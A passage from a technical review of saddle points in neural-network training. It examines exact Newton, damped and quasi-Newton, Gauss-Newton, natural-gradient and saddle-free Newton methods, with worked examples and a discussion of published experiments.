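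Recent work has improved the search methods, but mostly on problems where the answer is known. *A Stochastic Algorithm for Searching Saddle Points with Convergence Guarantee* (2025) and *A Derivative-Free Saddle-search Algorithm With Linear Convergence Rate* (2026) both find degenerate saddles of linear networks. The 2026 paper does so for a five-layer network with 440 weights, using only loss values, not gradients.

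*Hybrid Newton-BFGS high-index saddle dynamics for accelerating saddle-point searches* (2026) tests its algorithm on a nonlinear network. The test takes a local minimum of a network with 30 parameters and splits neurons to create a connected set of degenerate saddles in a wider network. The algorithm converges to this set when it starts nearby, which shows that a Newton-type search can work despite zero eigenvalues close to a saddle. The test does not show that the search can find unknown saddles from ordinary training points.

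*A Second-Order Method for Locating Critical Points of Prescribed Index* (2026) points out that Newton's method also gives no control over the index of the critical point it reaches. The paper develops an alternative that converges only to critical points with a chosen number of negative Hessian eigenvalues. Fixing that number in advance and then recording the loss would test the loss–index curve in a more controlled way than using Newton's method.

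Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, study saddles by varying the strength of weight decay. They show analytically that saddles govern abrupt changes in what a network learns. In their MNIST experiments, saddles mark transitions between networks that recognize different sets of digits. They do not count the saddles.

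*Critical Points of Degenerate Metrics on Algebraic Varieties* (2025) counts critical points algebraically instead of searching for them numerically. It does this for deep linear networks and a simplified attention layer when there are fewer data points than parameters. The count includes complex-valued solutions, so it does not directly give the number of real saddles.

*Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (2026) studies phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a hidden vector from measurements whose signs are unknown. The model resembles a network with a single nonlinear unit. In the high-dimensional limit, its critical points concentrate in a narrow band of loss values, and the Hessian at a typical critical point has a small but nonzero fraction of negative eigenvalues. This supports part of the random-function picture in one nonlinear model without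 relying on a numerical search to identify critical points.

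## Networks trained with exact Newton steps

The searches described so far mostly started from partly trained networks. Rowan trained small networks from random initial weights using lightly damped exact Newton steps. This is the most direct test of whether the attraction to saddles harms training. Most runs ended at a network that outputs zero for every input.

### The zero-output solution

Rowan's networks have no output bias, so their output is f(x) = Σ wₖhₖ(x), where the hₖ are the features from the last hidden layer and the wₖ are the output weights. For a target function v, the loss is

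L = ½ ∫ (f(x) − v(x))² dx, over x from 0 to 1.

The derivative of L with respect to the output weight wₖ is ∫ (f − v)hₖ dx. The derivative with respect to any hidden-layer weight or bias θ is ∫ (f − v) Σ wₖ(∂hₖ/∂θ) dx. If all the output weights are zero, the hidden-layer derivatives vanish and the output derivatives become −∫ vhₖ dx. These are also zero if every feature hₖ is orthogonal to the target v, meaning that their product averages to zero. The network is then at a critical point, although it has learned nothing about the target.

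Rowan's regression target was 2 sin(4πx), for which the loss at zero output is 1. A constant feature is orthogonal to this target because the sine completes two full periods. In the run Rowan illustrates, nine of the ten features became constant, and the tenth resembled sin(πx) plus a constant, which is also orthogonal to the target. Adding an output bias would not remove the critical point, because the target's mean is zero and the bias could stay at zero.

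### Why it is usually a saddle

Rowan classified the endpoint by computing the Hessian's eigenvalues, but their signs can also be derived from the structure of the network. With the output weights listed first, the Hessian at a zero-output critical point has the block form

H = [[A, B], [Bᵀ, 0]].

The entries of A are ∫ hⱼhₖ dx, and those of B are −∫ v(∂hⱼ/∂θ) dx. The block for the inner parameters is zero because every term in it contains an output weight.

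Suppose the output weights change by a small vector u and the inner parameters by q. To second order, the loss changes by

½uᵀAu + uᵀBq.

If B is not zero, some choice of u and q makes uᵀBq negative. Making q large relative to u lets this term outweigh the first term, so the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. Reversing the sign of q makes the change in loss positive, so the Hessian also has a positive eigenvalue and the point is a strict saddle. The loss falls when a feature becomes slightly correlated with the target and receives a small output weight of the right sign. If B is zero, the second derivatives may not determine whether the point is a minimum, a maximum or a saddle, as at the origin of the three-weight network.

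A circle with a trainable radius is a small example. The loss is half the squared distance from a point on the circle to the target (2, 2). When the radius is zero and the point's direction is perpendicular to the target, the second derivative with respect to the radius is A = 1, and the mixed derivative with respect to the radius and angle is B = ±2√2. The Hessian's eigenvalues are about 3.37 and −2.37, so this point is a saddle.

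The block sizes explain the eigenvalues of the larger network's Hessian. The network's two hidden layers of ten units have 130 parameters, and it has ten output weights, so A is 10 by 10, B is 10 by 130 and the zero block is 130 by 130. The Hessian has at most ten positive eigenvalues, and its number of negative eigenvalues equals the rank of B, which is also at most ten. The rank is ten if each unit in the last hidden layer can become correlated with the target through a small change in its own incoming weights and bias, since those parameters affect no other unit in that layer. The Hessian then has 10 positive, 10 negative and 120 zero eigenvalues.

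This matches Rowan's numerical result, in which most eigenvalues were close to zero and the rest were split almost evenly between positive and negative. The even split is therefore not evidence that the Hessian resembles a random matrix. The index is only 10/140, or about 0.07.

The 120 zero eigenvalues also show that the saddle is not isolated. A zero-output critical point must satisfy 20 equations, ten that set the output weights to zero and ten that make the features orthogonal to the target. With 140 parameters, this leaves a 120-dimensional surface of such points, which is consistent with Rowan's finding that the features differed between runs. Fitting the target exactly at all 100 grid points would impose 100 equations. That zero-output saddles have to satisfy only 20 may help explain why Newton's method reaches them so often, a question that Rowan leaves open.

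### Regression and differential equations

All of Rowan's networks had two hidden layers of ten units. Some used sine activations instead of tanh, to make rapidly varying features easier to produce. Others took Fourier features as input: 20 sines and cosines of x with random frequencies.

| Problem | Activation | Parameters | Step size | Damping | Gradient cutoff | Runs ending at zero output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
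| Regression | tanh | 140 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10⁻⁵ | 9 of 10 |
| Regression | sine | 140 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 10⁻³ | 4 of 5 |
| Regression, Fourier features | tanh | 330 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 10⁻³ | about half |
| 1D differential equation | sine | 140 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 of 5 |
| 2D differential equation | sine | 150 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | one example, no count |

Most of the other runs with Fourier features did not converge. With sine activations or Fourier features, the final features varied rapidly and differed from one another, but they were still orthogonal to the target.

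The last two problems use physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation instead of fitting known outputs. The one-dimensional equation is u″ + v = 0, with v = 100 sin(4πx) and u equal to zero at both ends. The loss is half the average squared value of f″ + v. At a zero-output critical point, the second derivative of each feature must now be orthogonal to v, and the Hessian has the same block form with hₖ″ in place of hₖ.

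The two-dimensional problem is a diffusion-reaction equation on a square. Newton's method again ended at a saddle point where the network outputs zero and the loss is 1,250. Adam reduced the loss nearly to zero with the same architecture, so the network can represent the solution. Rowan also checked that Adam could fit the regression target.

The evidence is strongest for the first regression problem because its cutoff corresponds to a squared gradient length of 10⁻¹⁰, which Frye and colleagues found necessary for identifying critical points reliably. The cutoffs for the other problems are looser, although Rowan also tracked how close the features came to being orthogonal to the target. The failure rates are uncertain because there were so few runs. For nine failures in ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 55% to almost 100%.

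### Would free curvature be useless?

Rowan's experiments support the claim that exact Newton steps with small, fixed damping often fail on these small problems. This is narrower than Rowan's conclusion that the true inverse Hessian would not be useful even if it required no computation. The Hessian identifies directions of negative curvature, which an algorithm can use to leave a saddle. In Rowan's test on the torus, the saddle-free Newton method, which starts from the exact Hessian, reached a minimum in all 15 runs.

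The damping was too weak to rule out attraction to saddles. Relative to the curvature, it was weaker still in the differential equations, where the damping constant stayed at 0.1 or below even though the block B was larger. B is proportional to v, whose amplitude was 100 instead of 2, and the second derivatives of rapidly varying features enlarge B further.

Rowan's update also accepts every step, even those that raise the loss. Rejecting those steps would help only in some runs. The random output weights are as likely to be positive as negative, so the average starting loss in the regression problem is slightly above 1, and moving to zero output can lower it. But once the loss is below 1, a method that accepts only decreases can never return to a zero-output point.

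All the runs were full-batch, so every step used all the grid points. Large networks usually train on mini-batches, small random subsets of the data. Features that are orthogonal to the target over the whole dataset are generally not orthogonal to it on each mini-batch, so the saddle would shift from step to step. Newton's method might still stay near zero output, but these experiments do not test that.

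### Successful training with the true Hessian

The clearest contrary result comes from Riedl, Spiliopoulos and Sirignano (2026), in *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit*. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 tanh units (3,000 parameters) on 128 samples of a function combining a straight line with four sine waves. Averaged over 100 random starts, damped Newton with the true Hessian reduced the loss considerably faster than gradient descent or Adam, both per step and in computing time.

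Their algorithm accepts a step only if the loss falls. It multiplies the damping constant by 0.8 after an accepted step, and after a rejected one it restores the old parameters and doubles the constant. From 0.0001, nine rejections in a row raise the constant above 0.05, and further rejections can raise it to 100. The damping can therefore grow until it exceeds the size of the most negative eigenvalue.

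Riedl and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed number of steps, a sufficiently wide network avoids the problem with high probability because its damped Hessian stays positive definite. Their network divides the sum over its N hidden units by N^β, where β is between ½ and 1. As N grows, the part of the Hessian that can have negative eigenvalues shrinks faster than the damping, and the ratio of the two is proportional to N^(β−1). With the experiment's value of β = 0.52, going from 10 to 1,000 units reduces this ratio about ninefold.

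In such a network each parameter barely moves, and the loss behaves like a convex quadratic. The zero-output saddles still exist, but the features would have to change substantially to become orthogonal to the target. This explains the difference from Rowan's results without contradicting the local argument for attraction to saddles. The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer and full-batch training. It also assumes that no two inputs lie on the same line through the origin. One-dimensional inputs all lie on the same line, so the experiment does not strictly satisfy the theorem's conditions.

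*Global Convergence of Second-Order Methods for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Riedl, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, 2026) extends the proof to second-order linear differential equations, which include both of Rowan's examples. The part of the Hessian that can have negative curvature again becomes negligible relative to the damping as the network gets wider.

Exact Hessians had already proved useful late in training when Rowan described exact Newton methods as unexplored. *Challenges in Training PINNs* (Rathore, Lei and colleagues, 2024), which Rowan cites as an example of quasi-Newton training, also tests a damped Newton method that uses exact Hessian-vector products and a line search. After Adam and L-BFGS, a low-memory version of BFGS, had stopped making progress on three differential equations, the Newton method reduced the loss by a further factor of 16 to 18, while gradient descent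 from the same points gave no improvement. These runs began at low loss, so they do not show that the method would succeed from random weights.

In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks*, Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026) found that the losses in their two example problems look smooth and convex near the solution. This is consistent with the success of Newton's method late in training and does not rule out saddles farther from the solution.

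In *Variational Boosting for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Vo and Protopapas (2026) build a solution from a series of deliberately small networks, each correcting the error left by the previous ones. They use full Newton steps for simple ordinary differential equations, increasing the damping when the smallest eigenvalue is negative and limiting the length of each step. For their other problems, they use networks with more parameters and no second-order methods.

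Other evidence supports Rowan's doubts about the full Hessian, but for a different reason. In *Error whitening*, Best McKay, Wetton and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Newton's method that approximated the full Hessian, set its negative eigenvalues to zero and chose each step size by a line search. It failed to train a network on the Allen–Cahn equation, a standard difficult test problem, even with twice as many steps as Gauss-Newton, which succeeded. Best McKay and colleagues attribute the difference to the second derivatives of the network's output. The Gauss-Newton matrix leaves these out, while in Newton's method they turn the step away from the direction that best reduces the errors. Removing negative curvature may therefore not be enough to make Newton's method competitive.

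### What a larger test would need

None of these studies repeats Rowan's runs, and too many settings differ to tell which one prevents the failure. Compared with Rowan, Riedl and colleagues used a much wider network with one hidden layer instead of two, a scaled output, adaptive damping and a test for lower loss. A controlled experiment would change these one at a time from the same random initializations, and could, for example, train Rowan's network with adaptive damping and the wide network with fixed damping. About 100 runs per setting would estimate each failure rate to within roughly ten percentage points.

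Such an experiment would require little compute. The Hessian of a 3,000-parameter network takes up only 36 megabytes, so researchers could compute all its eigenvalues, along with the gradient length, at every endpoint. Extending the test to deep networks with millions of parameters would require mini-batches and Hessian-vector products, which would make the endpoints harder to classify.

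## Remedies that replace the Hessian with a positive definite matrix

Exact Newton steps lead to saddles because they divide the gradient g by negative curvature. Most practical second-order methods avoid this by replacing the Hessian H with a positive definite matrix P, called a preconditioner, and taking the step −ηP⁻¹g. Sufficiently damped Newton methods, BFGS, Gauss-Newton and natural gradient all have this form. They build P differently, which affects how fast they leave a saddle.

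### Why positive definiteness is enough

The slope of the loss along the step is −ηgᵀP⁻¹g. If P is positive definite, so is P⁻¹, and the slope is negative wherever the gradient is not zero. A short enough step therefore lowers the loss, whatever the eigenvalues of H.

Near a critical point, the gradient at displacement d is approximately Hd, so each step multiplies d by the matrix I − ηP⁻¹H. Whether the displacement grows depends on the eigenvalues of P⁻¹H. These are the same as the eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix

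K = P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2).

For any vector w, wᵀKw equals vᵀHv, where v = P^(−1/2)w. Each w corresponds to exactly one v, so a subspace on which H has negative curvature corresponds to a subspace of the same dimension on which K does. P⁻¹H therefore has the same number of negative eigenvalues as H, a result known as Sylvester's law of inertia.

An eigenvalue −μ of P⁻¹H multiplies the displacement along its eigenvector by 1 + ημ, which is greater than 1. Every strict saddle therefore repels the method in at least one direction, and a nondegenerate maximum repels it in all directions. This holds even if P does not resemble H. On the saddle 5x² − y², a preconditioner with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has different eigenvalues and eigenvectors from H, but P⁻¹H still has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, about 6.38 and −1.05, as H does.

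If the positive definite matrix P is fixed, the substitution u = P^(1/2)θ turns the method into ordinary gradient descent. Lee and colleagues' theorem then applies, so with a small enough step size the method almost never converges to a strict saddle from a random start. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extends the result to several other methods, including mirror descent, which behaves near a critical point like gradient descent with a preconditioner that varies with position.

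These theorems don't directly cover a matrix built from past steps, as in BFGS. They also don't cover step sizes chosen by a precise line search, and Lee and colleagues warn that a method using one may still get stuck. In both cases, though, if every step lowers the loss, the method can't return to a saddle once its loss is below the loss at that saddle.

The argument requires negative curvature, which the three-weight loss ½(abc − 1)² lacks at the origin. H is zero there, so P⁻¹H is also zero and no preconditioner produces this kind of repulsion.

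### Discarding a direction and rescaling it

Dauphin and colleagues argued in 2014 that methods that ignore negative curvature, including truncated Newton methods and BFGS, "cannot escape saddle points". This is true only of methods that discard the gradient along directions of negative curvature. For example, on 5x² − y², a method that takes Newton steps only along directions of positive curvature moves from (1, 0.1) to (0, 0.1) and stops, although the gradient there is (0, −0.2).

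A method that replaces the negative eigenvalues of the Hessian H with positive numbers keeps the gradient component along the negative-curvature directions. It therefore moves away from the saddle, though it may do so much too slowly or too fast. Setting the negative eigenvalues to zero can either keep or discard this component. An algorithm that then skips directions with zero eigenvalues discards it, while one that adds a damping constant α divides it by α and leaves the saddle.

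Even truncated Newton methods don't necessarily discard these directions. They solve for the Newton step by conjugate gradients, starting with the direction −g, and some versions stop when they encounter a direction of negative curvature. From (1, 0.1), the first direction has positive curvature and the second negative. Stopping there moves the iterate to about (−0.0005, 0.12), farther from the saddle along y. At the new point even −g has negative curvature, and an algorithm that falls back on a gradient step continues to move away.

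### Enough damping, and its cost

The matrix H + αI is positive definite only if α exceeds the size of the most negative eigenvalue. For 5x² − y², α must exceed 2. The loss in the table is 5x² − y² + 0.005z², where the third parameter z has curvature 0.01 and is included to show the effect on weakly curved directions. All steps have full length (η = 1).

| Damping α | Damped curvature (x, y) | (x, y) after one step from (1, 0.1) | Steps to reduce z to 1% |
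|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 12.1, 0.1 | (0.17, 2.10) | 970 |
| 10 | 20, 8 | (0.50, 0.125) | 4,608 |

With α = 2.1, the damped curvature along y is only 0.1, so the step along y is twenty times the distance from the saddle. The quadratic approximation of a real loss may not hold that far away. With α = 10, the step is moderate, but y grows by only 25%, and progress along z is almost five times slower than with α = 2.1. An undamped Newton step would bring z to zero. One direction of strong negative curvature can therefore slow the method in every weakly curved direction.

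A damping constant α that works at one point may be too small or too large at another. In *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, Martens (2010) rejected fixed damping mainly because the scale of the curvature changes throughout training. Martens instead adjusted α using the ratio of the actual change in the loss to the change predicted by the quadratic model. The algorithm multiplied α by 3/2 when this ratio was below ¼ and by 2/3 when it was above ¾.

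This rule measures how accurate the quadratic model is, not whether the loss is falling. On 5x² − y² the model is exact, so the ratio is 1 even for the exact Newton step from (0.1, 1), which raises the loss. With the true Hessian, the rule would then reduce the damping. With a positive definite matrix, the model always predicts a decrease, so a ratio above ¾ means the loss has fallen.

### BFGS and SR1

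BFGS estimates curvature from the change in the gradient, Δg, over the last step, Δθ. It requires its new matrix P to satisfy PΔθ = Δg. Multiplying both sides by Δθᵀ gives

ΔθᵀPΔθ = ΔθᵀΔg.

If P is positive definite, the left side is positive, so the right side must be positive too. This requirement, ΔθᵀΔg > 0, is the curvature condition. When it holds, the BFGS update preserves positive definiteness. If the loss is bounded below, a suitable line search can enforce the condition by lengthening the step until the downward slope has flattened enough. If the condition fails, the algorithm can skip the update.

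On 5x² − y², suppose BFGS starts with P equal to the identity matrix and takes a gradient step of size 0.05 from (1, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.11). ΔθᵀΔg is about 2.5, which is positive, so BFGS updates P. The new P has the correct curvature of about 10 along x, but it still has about 1 along y, where the true curvature is −2. The next full step leads to about (−0.001, 0.36). In two steps, BFGS has removed almost all the displacement along x and more than tripled y. Gradient descent with the same step size takes ten steps to reach y = 0.26.

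SR1 (symmetric rank-one) is a quasi-Newton method that has no curvature condition. Its update is

P + vvᵀ / (vᵀΔθ), where v = Δg − PΔθ.

Suppose BFGS and SR1 both start from the identity matrix and take a step of (0, 1) on the same saddle, which changes the gradient by (0, −2). BFGS would skip the update because ΔθᵀΔg is −2. SR1 applies it and stores the correct curvature of −2 along y, so its next uncorrected step brings y back to zero. Because its approximation is more accurate, SR1 is attracted to saddle points like the exact Newton method, unless it is combined with a procedure that handles negative curvature.

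Rowan ran BFGS from 15 starting points on the elliptical torus, and every run reached one of the two minima. Rowan concludes that quasi-Newton methods succeed because they do not approximate the true Hessian. The comparison with SR1 supports the narrower conclusion that success depends on the sign of the curvature. Where the curvature is positive, BFGS benefits from an accurate approximation.

### The Gauss-Newton matrix

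The earlier split of the Hessian for squared error extends to other losses as H = G + S. The Gauss-Newton matrix G is

G = (1/N) Σ JₖᵀCₖJₖ,

where Jₖ contains the first derivatives of the network's outputs on example k with respect to the parameters, and Cₖ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. S contains the second derivatives of the outputs, each multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. Gauss-Newton methods drop S and, in practice, add damping, which makes G + αI positive definite for any α > 0 if the loss is convex in the outputs.

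S dominates when the errors are large and the outputs barely respond to small parameter changes. Both conditions are common near saddles. In the two-weight network, G is zero at the saddle a = b = 0, so the Hessian equals S. The next table shows one full step from a = b = 0.1, where the loss is 0.490.

| Method | a = b after one step | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Newton | −0.002 | 0.500 |
| Gradient descent | 0.199 | 0.461 |
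| Gauss-Newton, α = 1 | 0.197 | 0.462 |
| Gauss-Newton, α = 0.1 | 0.925 | 0.010 |
| Gauss-Newton, no damping | 5.05 | 300 |

All the Gauss-Newton steps move away from the saddle, but the damping α determines their length because G's curvature in the direction of the steps is only 0.02. The Hessian's curvature in that direction is −0.97. With α = 1 the method is almost the same as gradient descent, and with no damping it overshoots the minimum at a = b = 1.

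Dropping S also affects convergence to minima. On Rowan's circle, G is 2 everywhere, but the curvature at the minimum is about 5.66. Near the minimum, a full Gauss-Newton step multiplies the angle from it by −1.83 and so moves farther away, while half a step multiplies the angle by −0.41 and converges. Near the maximum, a full step multiplies the angle from the maximum by 3.83. A positive definite matrix therefore moves the iterates away from the maximum, but they converge to the minimum only if the step is small enough.

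A more important case is the zero-output saddles in Rowan's regression networks, where all the output weights are zero and small changes to the inner parameters don't affect the output. The only nonzero block of G is therefore A, the block for the output weights. The blocks B and Bᵀ, which cause the negative curvature, belong to S. Since G + αI is positive definite for any α > 0, these saddles repel damped Gauss-Newton even with the small damping constants that Rowan used. Rerunning Rowan's experiments with G in place of H would test this.

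For piecewise linear activations, Botev and colleagues show that G and H have identical blocks for the weights within each layer, wherever the derivatives exist. S then contains only interactions between layers.

Martens found that G gave consistently better search directions than H on every problem tested, even where there was no negative curvature. Products with G also took about half the memory of products with H and ran nearly twice as fast. In *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014), Martens offers two speculative explanations for the better directions. First, the loss is bounded below, so negative curvature can't continue for long in any direction, and a quadratic model that includes it soon becomes wrong. Second, every example contributes nonnegative curvature to G, so contributions can't cancel, and small samples of the data give a more reliable estimate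 of G than of H.

*Saddle-free Hessian-free Optimization* (2015) cites the opposing view that negative curvature is crucial information and that the Gauss-Newton matrix G loses it. The two-weight example supports part of this objection, because Gauss-Newton can leave a saddle without S but then has no way to measure how far to move.

### Natural gradient and K-FAC

Natural gradient descent measures the size of a step by how much it changes the network's predictions. If the network predicts a probability distribution for each example, a small parameter change d changes these distributions by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of approximately ½dᵀFd. F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇log p (∇log p)ᵀ over the inputs and over targets drawn from the network's own predictions. The natural gradient step is −ηF⁻¹g.

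The Fisher information matrix F has no negative eigenvalues because it is an average of outer products of vectors with themselves. For squared error and for softmax with cross-entropy, it equals the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix G, up to a constant factor. If the predicted distribution approaches the true one near the optimum, F approaches the Hessian H. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* notes that natural gradient then behaves much like Newton's method. It can therefore match the speed of Newton's method near a good minimum without being attracted to saddle points.

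The Fisher information matrix F is as large as the Hessian. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015, approximates F with a separate block for each layer. Each block is a Kronecker product of two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has 10¹² entries and takes 4 terabytes at four bytes per entry. The two factors take 8 megabytes, and inverting them separately gives the inverse of the block.

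K-FAC treats the two factors as independent and omits all interactions between layers. These approximations change the speed of escape but not the repulsion, because the damped factors are still positive definite. In 2017, Botev and colleagues developed a related approximation to G and tested both methods on three standard benchmarks. Without tuning, both were competitive with well-tuned first-order methods.

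### Singular Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices

Without damping, F and G are often singular. On a dataset of N examples with m outputs each, the rank of G is at most Nm. The XOR problem has four examples, so for a network with nine weights and one output, at least five of G's eigenvalues are always zero.

Two identical hidden units also make G singular. Mizutani and Dreyfus (2010), in *An analysis on negative curvature induced by singularity in multi-layer neural-network learning*, examined what happens when the parameters of such units change by opposite amounts. The effects on the output cancel to first order, so G has zero curvature in these directions. S doesn't cancel. For the output weights and hidden biases of the two units, it contributes a block with rows (0, c) and (c, d), whose eigenvalues are

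½(d ± √(d² + 4c²)).

Here c is the sum over the examples of the error times the slope of the activation, and d is the output weight times the same sum with the second derivative in place of the slope. If c is not zero, one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative. The directions that separate the units therefore include negative curvature that G does not contain. Along these directions, damped Gauss-Newton takes the same step as gradient descent with step size η/α.

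Mizutani and Dreyfus also describe a more serious failure. If G is nearly singular, the Gauss-Newton direction can be numerically perpendicular to the gradient, and a line search along it makes no progress. They cite Powell's 1970 proof that undamped Gauss-Newton can converge to a point where the gradient is not zero. This is possible because positive definiteness guarantees only that the step points downhill, not how steeply. If κ is the ratio of P's largest to smallest eigenvalue, the cosine of the angle between the step and −g can be as low as

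2√κ / (1 + κ).

For κ = 10⁶ this is 0.002, about a tenth of a degree from perpendicular. A fixed positive damping constant prevents Powell's failure as long as G's largest eigenvalue stays bounded, because κ is then bounded too. Unlike Newton-MR, a method damped this way can't stall at a strict gradient-flat point, because its step P⁻¹g is zero only where g is zero.

*Dynamics of Learning in MLP* (Amari, Ozeki and colleagues, 2018) reaches a more favorable conclusion about natural gradient. It analyzes a network with two hidden units near the region where the units are identical. Part of this region often attracts gradient descent, which can stay there for a long time before random fluctuations carry it out. Natural gradient passes through at a finite speed. As the units become more alike, the gradient that would separate them shrinks, but so do the corresponding entries of F, and dividing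 by those entries offsets the smaller gradient.

The two accounts concern different settings. Amari and colleagues used the exact Fisher matrix, averaged over normally distributed inputs, with very small steps and smooth activations, so their analysis excludes ReLU. Mizutani and Dreyfus considered finite datasets and line searches. Damping prevents nearly perpendicular steps, but it also stops the offsetting effect once the relevant eigenvalues of F fall below α.

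Amari and colleagues also found that this attraction disappears if the network has two or more outputs that depend differently on the hidden units. Their simulations of gradient descent still showed plateaus, which they attributed to saddles with eigenvalues close to zero.

### Hessian-free optimization

Hessian-free optimization approximately solves Ps = −g for the step s, where g is the gradient and P is the positive definite matrix that replaces the Hessian. It uses conjugate gradients, which need only products of P with vectors, so it never builds a matrix. In the version that Martens applied to deep networks in 2010, P is G + αI, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix and α > 0 is a damping parameter.

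Conjugate gradients can be stopped early and still give a descent direction. If the solver starts from s = 0, each iteration lowers the quadratic model gᵀs + ½sᵀPs further below its initial value of zero. After any number of iterations, gᵀs is therefore less than −½sᵀPs, which is negative because P is positive definite. This proof fails if P has negative eigenvalues. Martens and Sutskever, in *Training Deep and Recurrent Networks with Hessian-Free Optimization*, also tried keeping the true Hessian and stopping at the first direction of negative curvature, but did not find this particularly effective for neural networks.

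The conjugate gradient solver stops when its recent iterations have improved the quadratic model by less than a small fraction, such as 0.0001. Each solve uses a single large mini-batch for all its matrix-vector products, because the method can break down if the matrix changes between iterations. Each solve needs the gradient only once, so the gradient can come from the full dataset.

Martens trained deep autoencoders this way from random weights and obtained better results than Hinton and Salakhutdinov had in 2006 with layer-by-layer pretraining. The method rarely needed more than 200 parameter updates, compared with tens of thousands for stochastic gradient descent, though each update could involve hundreds of matrix-vector products. Martens attributed the earlier difficulty of training these networks to narrow valleys, where gradient descent seems to stop, rather than poor local minima.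 The results show that a method that doesn't use negative curvature could train networks on which gradient descent had seemed to stall, but they don't show whether it passed any saddles.

### Evidence from training

Dauphin and colleagues reported less favorable results in 2014. On small image classifiers, damped Newton appeared to get stuck, and it fell further behind saddle-free Newton as network size increased. They chose the damping constant from a small set at each update, so these results are evidence against sufficient damping only if the constant exceeded the magnitude of the most negative curvature. They also tried a damped truncated Newton method "without much success" on a recurrent network whose training had stalled under stochastic gradient descent, but the stall alone does not show that the network was near a saddle.

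In *Small steps and giant leaps*, Henriques, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2018) tested several methods on a network with two linear layers. Under mild conditions, the only critical points of such a network are global minima and strict saddles. The map it had to learn was poorly scaled, with a condition number of 10⁵. Over 100 runs, two second-order methods, Levenberg–Marquardt (which uses damping) and BFGS, reached the solution in 9 and 43 iterations on average. Gradient descent with momentum and Adam both needed 95. Saddles therefore did not prevent any of these methods from reaching the solution.

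In the same paper, Henriques and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image network, with a low-compute approximation to Gauss-Newton. This method's best training error was 1.3%, compared with 2.1% for stochastic gradient descent, but its error on new images was 16.1%, compared with 12.8%.

More recent evidence comes mainly from physics-informed networks, and Rowan summarizes several results from 2025. Kiyani and colleagues found that self-scaled versions of BFGS and the related Broyden method markedly improved results on difficult equations. Urbán, Stefanou and Pons reported that small changes to the loss and to BFGS made the networks more accurate than finite difference methods. Wang and colleagues found that quasi-Newton methods reduce conflicts between the gradients of different loss terms. Ahmad and Israr developed a preconditioned quasi-Newton method that outperformed L-BFGS. The 2026 Allen–Cahn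 experiments of Best McKay and colleagues, described earlier, also favored Gauss-Newton.

Rowan finds it puzzling that quasi-Newton methods can be more accurate than Adam. If Adam's momentum helps it escape saddles and poor minima, a method without momentum should settle in the first minimum it finds. One possible explanation is that poor scaling, rather than saddles or poor minima, is the main obstacle late in training. This would fit the results of Rathore and colleagues, whose damped Newton method kept reducing the loss after Adam and L-BFGS had stalled.

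## The saddle-free Newton method

Methods that replace the Hessian with a positive definite matrix move away from strict saddles, but often at a speed that has little to do with the curvature there. The saddle-free Newton method keeps the size of the Hessian's curvature in every direction and changes only its sign where it is negative. Its step is

s = −|H|⁻¹g,

where |H| has the same eigenvectors as H and the absolute values of H's eigenvalues. Along each eigenvector, the method divides the gradient component by |λ| instead of λ.

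On the saddle 5x² − y², the gradient at (1, 0.1) is (10, −0.2). Dividing its components by the absolute values of the Hessian's eigenvalues, 10 and 2, gives (1, −0.1), and subtracting that from the starting point gives (0, 0.2). The step removes the displacement along x, as Newton's method does, but doubles the displacement along y, which Newton's method would also remove. Where all the eigenvalues are positive, |H| equals H and the two methods take the same step.

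Dauphin and colleagues credit the absolute-value idea to earlier work in numerical optimization, naming Nocedal and Wright's textbook *Numerical Optimization* and Murray's survey. They knew of no one who had justified using it far from a critical point or tested it in detail.

### Deriving the step

Near a saddle, |H| is easy to justify because it reverses only the components of the step that Newton's method sends the wrong way. Farther away, it is less clear that a matrix with altered eigenvalues still gives a sensible step. Pascanu and colleagues first gave an argument that applies at any point, and Dauphin and colleagues repeated it.

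A standard trust-region method minimizes the quadratic model of the loss within a ball around the current parameters. The derivation of saddle-free Newton uses the linear model L(θ) + gᵀs instead. This model has no minimum, so the limit on the step decides where the step ends. The limit is that the linear and quadratic models may differ by at most a tolerance τ:

½|sᵀHs| ≤ τ.

This region is hard to work with, and it is unbounded at a point with both positive and negative curvature. For 5x² − y², sᵀHs is zero on the two lines where the step along y is ±√5 times the step along x. The linear model decreases without limit along at least one of these lines, so the problem has no solution.

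The remedy is to use a smaller region. If sᵢ is the component of the step along the i-th eigenvector, then

|sᵀHs| = |Σ λᵢsᵢ²| ≤ Σ |λᵢ|sᵢ² = sᵀ|H|s.

Every step that satisfies ½sᵀ|H|s ≤ τ therefore also satisfies the original limit. The new region is an ellipsoid, short along strongly curved directions and long along weakly curved ones. Minimizing gᵀs within it with a Lagrange multiplier μ gives g + μ|H|s = 0, so

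s = −(1/μ)|H|⁻¹g.

Dauphin and colleagues absorb the factor 1/μ into the step size. The derivation therefore justifies the direction of the step but not its length.

The same inequality also implies that the quadratic model is never higher than L(θ) + gᵀs + ½sᵀ|H|s, and the full saddle-free step minimizes this upper bound. On a quadratic loss, the step therefore lowers the loss by at least ½gᵀ|H|⁻¹g. Along directions of negative curvature, a longer step would lower a quadratic loss further, so dividing by |λ| is a conservative choice there.

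### How fast the method leaves a saddle

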